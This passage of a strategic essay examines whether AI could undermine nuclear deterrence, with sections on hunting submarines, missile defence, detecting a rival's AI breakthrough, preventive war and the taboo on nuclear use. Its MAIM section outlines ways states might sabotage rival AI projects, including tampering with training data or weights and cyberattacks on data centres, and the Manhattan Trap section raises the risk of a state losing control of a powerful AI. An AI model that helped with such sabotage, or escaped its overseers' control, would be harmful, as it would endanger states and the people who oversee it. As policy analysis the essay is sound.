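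Nuclear powers kept hunting one another's submarines and building more accurate missiles long after either should have mattered, if second-strike forces were as safe as Jervis and Waltz assumed. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that this competition made sense because deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press think that more accurate missiles have made hardening less effective and that better sensors have done the same to hiding.

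Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power. A missile that lands twice as close therefore needs an eighth of the explosive power. Smaller explosions also kill fewer people nearby, which could make a leader more willing to consider attacking silos.

The Cold War partly supports Lieber and Press. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The tracking was never good enough for the United States to have disarmed the Soviet Union. A second-strike capability therefore needs constant work, and one side can fall behind for years. But no American president trusted the US advantage enough to attack, so the Cold War doesn't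 show that such an advantage brings dominance.

### How complete a disarming strike must be

Lalwani describes three ways AI could undermine a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the rival's weapons, prevent anyone from ordering their launch, or shoot them down in flight. It could also combine these methods.

Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. The table repeats this calculation for other success rates and a larger arsenal.

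| Chance of destroying each warhead | At least one of 100 survives | At least one of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 3% |

Real warheads do not survive independently of one another, because many share a submarine. If the 100 warheads were on four submarines and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each, the probability that any warhead survived would be only 4 per cent. But a surviving submarine would have 25 warheads. The expected number of surviving warheads is still one, as it would be if they survived independently, but the attacker is less likely to face retaliation and would suffer more if it came.

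An error that affects every target at once is more dangerous for the attacker. If an AI system has mistaken decoys for launchers, it may have done so everywhere. A leader who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole method is flawed therefore faces at least a 5 per cent chance of massive retaliation, however high the estimated chance of success against each target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that no one could test such an attack in advance. They doubt that a president would risk the country's cities by relying on an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon.

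Strategists disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Some think that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect, a view that *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls optimistic. The American government has long favoured damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the success rate of a first strike against 300 warheads rose from 90 to 99 per cent, the expected number of survivors would fall from 30 to three. AI could therefore change the military balance well before it made a perfect strike possible, and might make the stronger side's threats more credible. Whether the loss of three cities would be acceptable is a political judgement, and few disputes would justify it.

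### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

An attacker would have to find every missile submarine at sea and track them all until its weapons arrived. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, along with satellites that use lasers to find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. He grants that satellites would detect a submarine only some of the time, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

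Submarine crews can respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and their navies can jam or sabotage sensors. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. The Modern War Institute essay describes this as a contest between hiders and finders that has lasted since the start of the nuclear age, and predicts that AI will help both. For example, underwater drones could adjust their sound and movement to imitate a missile submarine. If each submarine had ten convincing imitators, an attacker would have to follow all eleven targets to be sure of following the real one.

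Missiles on trucks are probably easier for AI to find, because governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. But the attacker still has to hit a moving target. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover that area.

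Pimpale points out that missiles fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. This would cut the number of warheads needed per launcher from 45 to five, but a launcher that drove twice as fast would raise it to 20. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the actual area an attacker must hit is smaller, and an attacker who could track a launcher continuously and steer the missile in flight might need only one warhead. The defender's other remedies, such as hanging netting over roads and building dummy launchers, are also simple, and a state far behind in AI can still afford them.

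### Missile defence and attacks on command

A defensive system can look threatening to a rival because an attacker's missile defences would only need to stop the warheads that survived its first strike. In the earlier example, if the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 warheads and defences stop 90 per cent of the rest, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

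Such a defence is hard to build. Interceptors have less than half an hour to destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the attacker can add decoys for less than the defender pays for interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could predict trajectories and help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals can falsify during their own missile tests. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

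Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the most uncertain. An attack would have to stop orders from reaching any surviving weapon. The American command system has more than 150 component systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute essay. They use different networks and software, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Hackers would also need lasting access to these systems, and the defender might discover them in that time and conclude that war was about to begin.

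Cutting off a country's leaders does not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the crew to retaliate if an attack has destroyed Britain. Russia's Perimeter system has a similar purpose. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation briefly than to disarm the country attacked.

### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

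These countermeasures work partly because they cost less than the systems they defeat. Pimpale's main argument is that AI could reverse this. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold for the leader but not for its rival. He gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the leader could afford to build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

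But that example requires a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to 1 million dollars, the same price as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale's evidence suggests that even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies he examined, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so overall costs would fall by a factor of only two or three.

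To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that the price of components is largely the cost of design and testing. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over 100,000 dollars, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may well be right about such devices, but these savings do not apply to everything a missile-defence system needs. A leading country whose economy had outgrown its rival's might be able to pay more, even if defence cost more than the missiles it had to stop.

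The outcome also depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, according to Winter-Levy, there will be a dangerous period even if a countermeasure exists in principle. He thinks an AI that suddenly got much better at analysing existing intelligence would be especially dangerous because rivals might not notice, whereas they would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to respond. The leader would also need time to test its new abilities and change its military plans, and would probably not know how long its advantage would last.

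Rivals that do respond may protect their deterrent in ways that make everyone less safe, such as building more warheads, letting lower-ranking officers order a launch, or relying more heavily on automation. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could even make nuclear threats more effective, because a machine that is certain to retaliate removes the doubt about whether a leader would carry out a suicidal threat. Such a machine still has the same dangers as any automatic launch system.

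### Weapons nobody has foreseen

Everything so far assumes that AI improves weapons and sensors we can already imagine. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that superintelligence could speed up all military innovation, including kinds that no one now foresees. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove deterrence as well.

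Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in his essay series Situational Awareness. He imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of a couple of years would then bring complete dominance, even over nuclear powers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage a rival's nuclear forces from within, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

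Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the war as a failure of compellence because Saddam Hussein rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight. He stayed in power for another twelve years. The war shows that a technological lead can decide a battle against a state that cannot retaliate.

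We cannot rule out unforeseen weapons by listing countermeasures to the ones we know. In 1935 few generals could have planned for the atomic bomb. AI might also invent new defences, but the leader in AI would have those too. The argument that the leader could dominate is strongest if research accelerates so much that it can invent, build and deploy a weapon before its rivals realise they need to respond.

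Still, the claim requires more than rapid invention. The new weapon would have to defeat every part of a second-strike force designed to survive in many independent ways, and its owner would have to trust it without a full test. Some of Aschenbrenner's examples, such as remotely deactivating all nuclear weapons, have no known mechanism. A superintelligence might find one. That possibility alone is little reason to put a high probability on a strategic monopoly, but it is a reason for nuclear powers not to assume that today's deterrent will last.

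### The conquest of the Aztecs

In a single sentence, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The history supports this comparison less than the familiar story suggests.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. His men had steel weapons, crossbows and a few cannon, and they won battles against much larger forces. They entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, that November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. But in June 1520 the inhabitants drove them out, killing hundreds. Smallpox then reached the city and killed a large part of its population, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés returned to besiege Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and the city fell that August.

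Many of those allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long fought the Aztecs. Tlaxcala sided with the Spaniards against the rival it already feared, and so helped bring in a much stronger power. Technology alone had not been enough in June 1520. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, and Spain failed to conquer most of their land south of the Biobío River.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs supports part of the case for AI dominance. Moctezuma did not know what the newcomers wanted or could do, and let them into his capital. A state that leads in AI might likewise surprise its opponents, or win over their neighbours, who would then join it instead of balancing against it. But the Aztecs had no way to attack Spain, whereas a nuclear power that was losing a war could destroy its opponent's cities.

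### Coercion below the nuclear threshold

AI might be a better tool for coercion than nuclear weapons even if it never threatens a second-strike force. Most of the reasons Sechser and Fuhrmann give for why nuclear threats fail depend on how crude the weapons are. Robots and drones could seize territory without destroying it, and hackers could shut down a power grid for an hour, then for a day. A state would lose much less by carrying out such threats, so opponents would have more reason to believe them.

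The threat of nuclear retaliation would still limit what the leader could demand from another nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, according to Winter-Levy, and still cannot make it give up what it values most. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its population or infrastructure. The leader would therefore have to keep each demand too small to be worth a nuclear war. Many small demands could add up to a large change in the balance of power, but the victim could decide at any point that it had conceded enough.

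Most states do not have this protection. They have no nuclear weapons, and those with nuclear-armed allies depend on governments that would have to risk their own cities to defend them. AI could give the leading country far more power over unprotected states than nuclear weapons ever did, because that country could make threats it might be willing to carry out. If a country such as South Korea or Japan stopped trusting American protection, it would then have more reason to build nuclear weapons. It could probably do so within a few years, whereas it might never catch up with the leader in AI.

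## Detecting a rival's breakthrough and the temptation to strike first

A state that fears a rival's AI has to find out how advanced that AI is. The seventh lesson, that states can detect a rival's breakthrough, holds only if the breakthrough leaves a physical trace, like the radioactive debris that revealed the Soviet bomb in 1949.

### How air samples revealed the Soviet test

The United States had no spies who could report on the Soviet programme, as the historian Michael Gordin recalls in Cabinet (2009), so it had to look for physical signs from a distance. Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force that job in September 1947. Three months later, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, a panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques existed. Burr records that an interim detection network did not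 operate routinely until the spring of 1949.

That network had raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, before an aircraft collected the first Soviet debris on 3 September. Analysts were therefore careful with this 112th alert. On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed three possible explanations: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, or gases from America's own plutonium plant at Hanford, which low winds might have carried west.

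British aircraft found more debris north of Scotland, and navy scientists found some in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Chemists can date such debris by comparing isotopes that decay at different rates. A reactor produces fission products over months, so they differ in age, while a bomb produces them all in an instant. From these samples, the air force concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August.

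Some officials still doubted that the Soviets had tested a bomb, and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, thought a Soviet reactor might have blown up. Notes by the White House aide George Elsey, in the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949), show that Truman delayed the news because he wanted to be sure. Britain was also about to devalue the pound, and he thought two shocks at once would be too much. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he announced an "atomic explosion" and avoided calling it a bomb. In January 1953, just after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced that the Russians had a working bomb, although they had tested three by then.

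The debris also came too late to help anyone who wanted to stop the Soviet programme. CIA agents had earlier obtained details of a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany that made distilled calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to produce uranium metal, but the analysts who wrote the CIA's estimates did not consider this evidence.

### Races against imagined rivals

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, where chemists had discovered fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists continued with a small reactor project that never achieved a sustained chain reaction. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos as a result, but the Manhattan Project continued at full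 speed.

By then the Allies had spent a year sabotaging the German project, which needed heavy water from a plant in Norway. They were trying to stop Germany from building a bomb, but Germany was not building one. Commandos blew up the plant's equipment in February 1943, and the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers attacked in November, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 more Norwegians.

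After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that it was far ahead in long-range missiles too. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, using pictures from the new Corona satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead all along. Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Even after the estimate was corrected, Kennedy's government went on to order about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

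Both mistakes lasted until someone could read the rival's papers or count its launchers.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Specialists disagree about what an AI breakthrough would be and when to expect one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of separate essays, contains forecasts for AGI that differ by decades. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away. Part of the disagreement is over what AGI means. An intelligence agency told to report when a rival reaches AGI would first have to decide what to look for.

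AI ability also rises gradually, and test scores depend on how people run the test. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one. So two agencies could test the same weights and reach opposite conclusions about what the model can do.

A developer might not let outsiders test its best model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. A company that used its strongest model only for its own research would have no customers for it and no reason to publish its scores.

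Outsiders can still learn a good deal from other signs.

| What rivals can watch | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, size and speed of construction | What the chips are working on |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Whether they serve customers or do research |
| Chip purchases | A developer's likely capacity | Smuggled and rented chips |
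| Staff and publications | Whom a project hires and what it stops publishing | What the secret work has achieved |
| Released models | A minimum level of ability | Better models that the developer keeps private |

The second row matters most for recursive self-improvement. AI systems that do research consist largely of models running on ordinary chips, much like AI systems that answer customers' questions, so a rival could not use satellite images to tell them apart.

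A sudden stop in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not tell how far they had got.

Espionage could fill many of the gaps. IAPS expects China to be able to follow technical developments inside American AI projects, because American security probably won't keep its spies out. Yet influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government might therefore receive accurate reports and dismiss them, much as the CIA's analysts overlooked the calcium factory.

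Kreps thinks this uncertain period is more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments that cannot see a rival's abilities assume the worst. She would prefer fast progress that is open enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. AGI might later help them predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Her argument depends heavily on openness, because fast progress in secret would shorten the uncertain period but leave rivals even less sure of how they compared. She concedes that a state puts itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival hides.

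### Why a late warning would cost more

The United States misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, but the mistake did little harm because the Soviet Union then took years to build an arsenal. A similar mistake could do far more harm if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the follower in the earlier growth model always has three-month-old information about the leader. The table shows how the follower would misjudge the leader's relative ability at month 23.

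| Strength of feedback | Leader's actual advantage | Advantage the follower sees |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| p = 1 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| p = 2 | 7.00 | 1.75 |

Without feedback, old information causes only a small error. With the strongest feedback, the follower believes the leader is less than twice as able when the leader is seven times as able. If the follower had planned to intervene once the leader became three times as able, it should have acted at month 21, but with three-month-old information it does not see the ratio pass 2 before month 24.

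A government that believes a lead could become permanent therefore has reason to act on early and uncertain signs, many of which will be false alarms. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any quarter that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. An agency detects 90 per cent of real cases but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of other quarters. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real, because a rival is so rarely close to a breakthrough. In 1949 the air force could check its alert by collecting more debris. An agency that suspected a secret AI project might have less time and no comparable way to check.

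### The American debate on preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position if it fights later. Some people proposed such a war against the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before the country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control.

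The proposals continued after 1949, when the United States had lost its atomic monopoly but still had the lead. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. Truman publicly rejected preventive war. NSC 68 also rejected it, arguing that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

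American planners had reasons for restraint in their small arsenal and the Soviet army in Europe, but they also had only a poor idea of where the Soviet atomic plants were. Mistaken intelligence estimates may also have helped keep the peace, since anyone who believed in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was five years away could put off deciding whether to strike. Better intelligence does not always make war less likely, because it can also show a government what to attack and how little time it has left.

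In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed how AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know that it had it, while a state that feared a rival's AGI would have to guess. The American debate over preventive war fits this finding, because it took place in the country that had the bomb.

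### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to be willing to attack to prevent a monopoly. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use that willingness as a deterrent. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, so that a bid for dominance no longer seems worth starting.

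The trigger for a first strike is a project that rivals interpret as a bid for dominance. The clearest example is one aimed at rapid recursive self-improvement. Other states would have reason to stop it whether or not they expected it to work. If it worked, its owner could dominate them, and if its owner lost control of the AI, everyone might suffer.

A threatened state could respond in increasingly severe ways:

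1. Espionage, to find out what the project is doing and how close it is to success.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training data, code or weights so that the model turns out worse than its developer expected.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on the cooling systems of data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the data centres, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think will probably be unnecessary.
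5. Threats against the rival's other assets, or a wider war.

One precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

The proposal would keep the peace only if each state can see what its rivals are doing and disable their projects, and if all of them know in advance how the others would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building data centres far from cities so that attacks on them would kill few people. They also propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that keep commercial secrets confidential, to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the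 relationship between the leading AI powers.

### Whether the threats would deter

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. AI takes over research one task at a time. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to act at 50, 80 or 99 per cent, and the American government would have to guess which threshold it had chosen.

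MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM also assumes there is some level of AI progress that states can both notice and interrupt in time. An earlier trigger for intervention would leave more time to act but would also cover more ordinary research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes.

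Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics of MAIM that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects whatever anyone recommends, and policy should aim to make that temptation less dangerous. This is a good answer to people who think MAIM would create the danger, but it leaves open what should trigger sabotage. Vague threats can sometimes deter. NATO never specified which Soviet advance would lead it to use nuclear weapons, but everyone would have seen Soviet tanks cross the border, and it would be much harder to see a rival hand its AI research over to AI.

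A developer could also make its project harder to destroy by spreading its chips across many sites and keeping copies of its weights elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a developer could not block every route for sabotage, from power supplies to blackmailed employees. That is probably true, but most attacks would only delay the project, since its researchers would keep what they had learned. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, destroying half of a laboratory's chips might delay it by about eight months, or less if it could buy or rent replacements.

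Attacks also encourage secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear weapons programme in secret. A state that had lost one data centre to sabotage would have a strong reason to hide the next, which would weaken MAIM because it depends on rivals being able to see each other's AI projects.

Escalation is the most serious problem, because many of the targets would be on a nuclear power's own territory. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither of those countries has nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is safer because the developer may blame a bug, but a developer that blames a bug will not feel threatened, so covert sabotage deters badly. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may wrongly blame its rival.

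Remote data centres and an order of escalation that both sides understand would reduce these dangers, but each state would still have to trust its rival to stop at the expected step. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr rejects threats of preventive war as a way to manage the transition. He would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

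### The Manhattan Trap

The same danger of attack is an argument against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument two assumptions often used to justify an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

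If both are true, China would have to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It would also have to act before the project succeeded, because by assumption it could not resist afterwards. It might hope that a limited cyber or conventional attack would not provoke nuclear retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for a racing state such as the United States to avoid a significant risk of great-power war. Its rivals might not realise what is at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the project's size. Or its rivals might hold off from attacking because they believe they can win the race themselves, but they would believe this only if the race were close, in which case the racing state could lose.

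They add two dangers that remain even if no one attacks. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would make control hardest. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enough power at home to escape democratic checks. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to, as in the Stag Hunt.

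This is a strong argument against people who hold both assumptions, but many supporters of AI competition don't hold both. A government may only want a stronger economy or gradually better weapons, and Katzke and Futerman agree that keeping a general technological lead need not mean racing to superintelligence. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the first assumption because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. He concludes that there is less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will build AGI first.

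Katzke and Futerman's proposal for escaping the race is less convincing. It requires states to verify that nobody is building superintelligence, and they expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on distinct hardware or watermarks to make military systems recognisable. A secret government project might be as easy to distinguish as Katzke and Futerman expect, but private companies now develop the most advanced AI and sell versions of it to the public.

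### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if it is false. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it. He divides the possible remedies into protection, threats of retaliation and positive inducements, such as sharing technology.

Defenders can harden data centres, hide them and build spare capacity, but this is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever they have left exposed. Hiding a data centre also leaves rivals less certain about what is inside. Poor odds normally discourage an attack because the attacker loses a lot if it fails, but a cyberattack may take so little effort and risk that it is worth trying anyway. Threats of retaliation work badly if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. Inducements avoid these problems, but a state that believes its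 survival is at stake may find no offer good enough.

In April 2026, RAND researchers proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter the military abilities that a rival's AI might produce, without trying to slow the race. Unlike MAIM, the strategy does not depend on anyone recognising the decisive moment, but the United States would need enough time to respond, which a very rapid takeoff might not allow.

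China might also prefer not to attack. Mueller points out that it could let American companies do the pioneering research, obtain the results through espionage, and try to put them to use faster than the United States does. Under that plan, China would lose a valuable source of information if it destroyed an American laboratory.

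## The missing line between use and non-use

Even a government that could see everything its rival did with AI would have to decide which acts it would not tolerate. Nuclear weapons make that decision fairly easy, because everyone would know if a state used one. The eighth lesson, that a clear line of non-use can hold, applies only if there is a recognisable act for states to refrain from.

### How enemies kept to a rule they had not negotiated

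During the Korean War, the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb targets in China. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb the vital port of Pusan. The two sides had not negotiated these limits. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces long passages from *Arms and Influence* (1966), in which Thomas Schelling explained them. Enemies bargain mostly through what they do, so they can't settle on a detailed rule, but they can settle on a limit that both already recognise, such as a river, a border or a type of weapon.

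"No nuclear weapons" is a limit of this kind. If a state used a few, its enemy would have to guess where it meant to stop. Schelling asked why ten should be acceptable but not eleven, how close to a village they could fall, and how desperate a situation had to be to justify using them. None of these questions has an obvious answer, so two enemies who could not talk would be unlikely to choose the same one.

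In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) argued that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. The limit on their use does not depend on how much damage they do. By about 1960, the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. If both sides expect a war to become far more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, each will be reluctant to use a nuclear weapon first, whatever that expectation is based on.

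Some American leaders disliked the limit. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told colleagues they had to "remove the taboo" from nuclear weapons. Two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". But he never used them, and by 1964 President Johnson could point to 19 years without nuclear use. Schelling thought those years had become a reason for restraint.

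Later governments worked to keep the line sharp. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and does less damage to buildings, feared that a more acceptable nuclear weapon would make it easier to use the others. In the 1970s, American arms controllers rejected even a proposal to generate electricity from small underground nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on conventional forces that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling considered this arms control without a treaty.

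### Taboo or calculation

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gave a more moral explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared the decision to bomb Japan with American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In the three later wars, the opponents had no usable nuclear weapons, so fear of direct retaliation does not fully explain American restraint. During the Korean War, officials mostly treated public revulsion as a political risk. By 1991, according to Tannenwald, they regarded nuclear use as almost unthinkable. She credited anti-nuclear movements and non-nuclear states with much of this change. She also found that the taboo made very destructive conventional bombing seem acceptable by comparison.

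Others put more weight on self-interest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby observes that the only nuclear attacks took place while one country had a monopoly, and that using the bomb became very risky once others had it. This may explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, since the Soviet Union could have responded on behalf of its allies. It works less well for the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where Schelling thought nobody had even considered using them. They may also have had little military value there. Colin Powell, the top American officer during the Gulf War, wrote that seriously damaging one Iraqi division dispersed in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

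Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo with a survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). A representative sample of Americans read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles. The story gave similar civilian death tolls for both options but varied their chances of success. When both options had a 90 per cent chance, about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance was cut to 45 per cent, about half did.

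Sagan and Valentino raised the moral stakes in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States could either continue a ground invasion and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to try to force a surrender. Participants read different versions of this scenario.

| Attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
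| Conventional | 100,000 | 67.3% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

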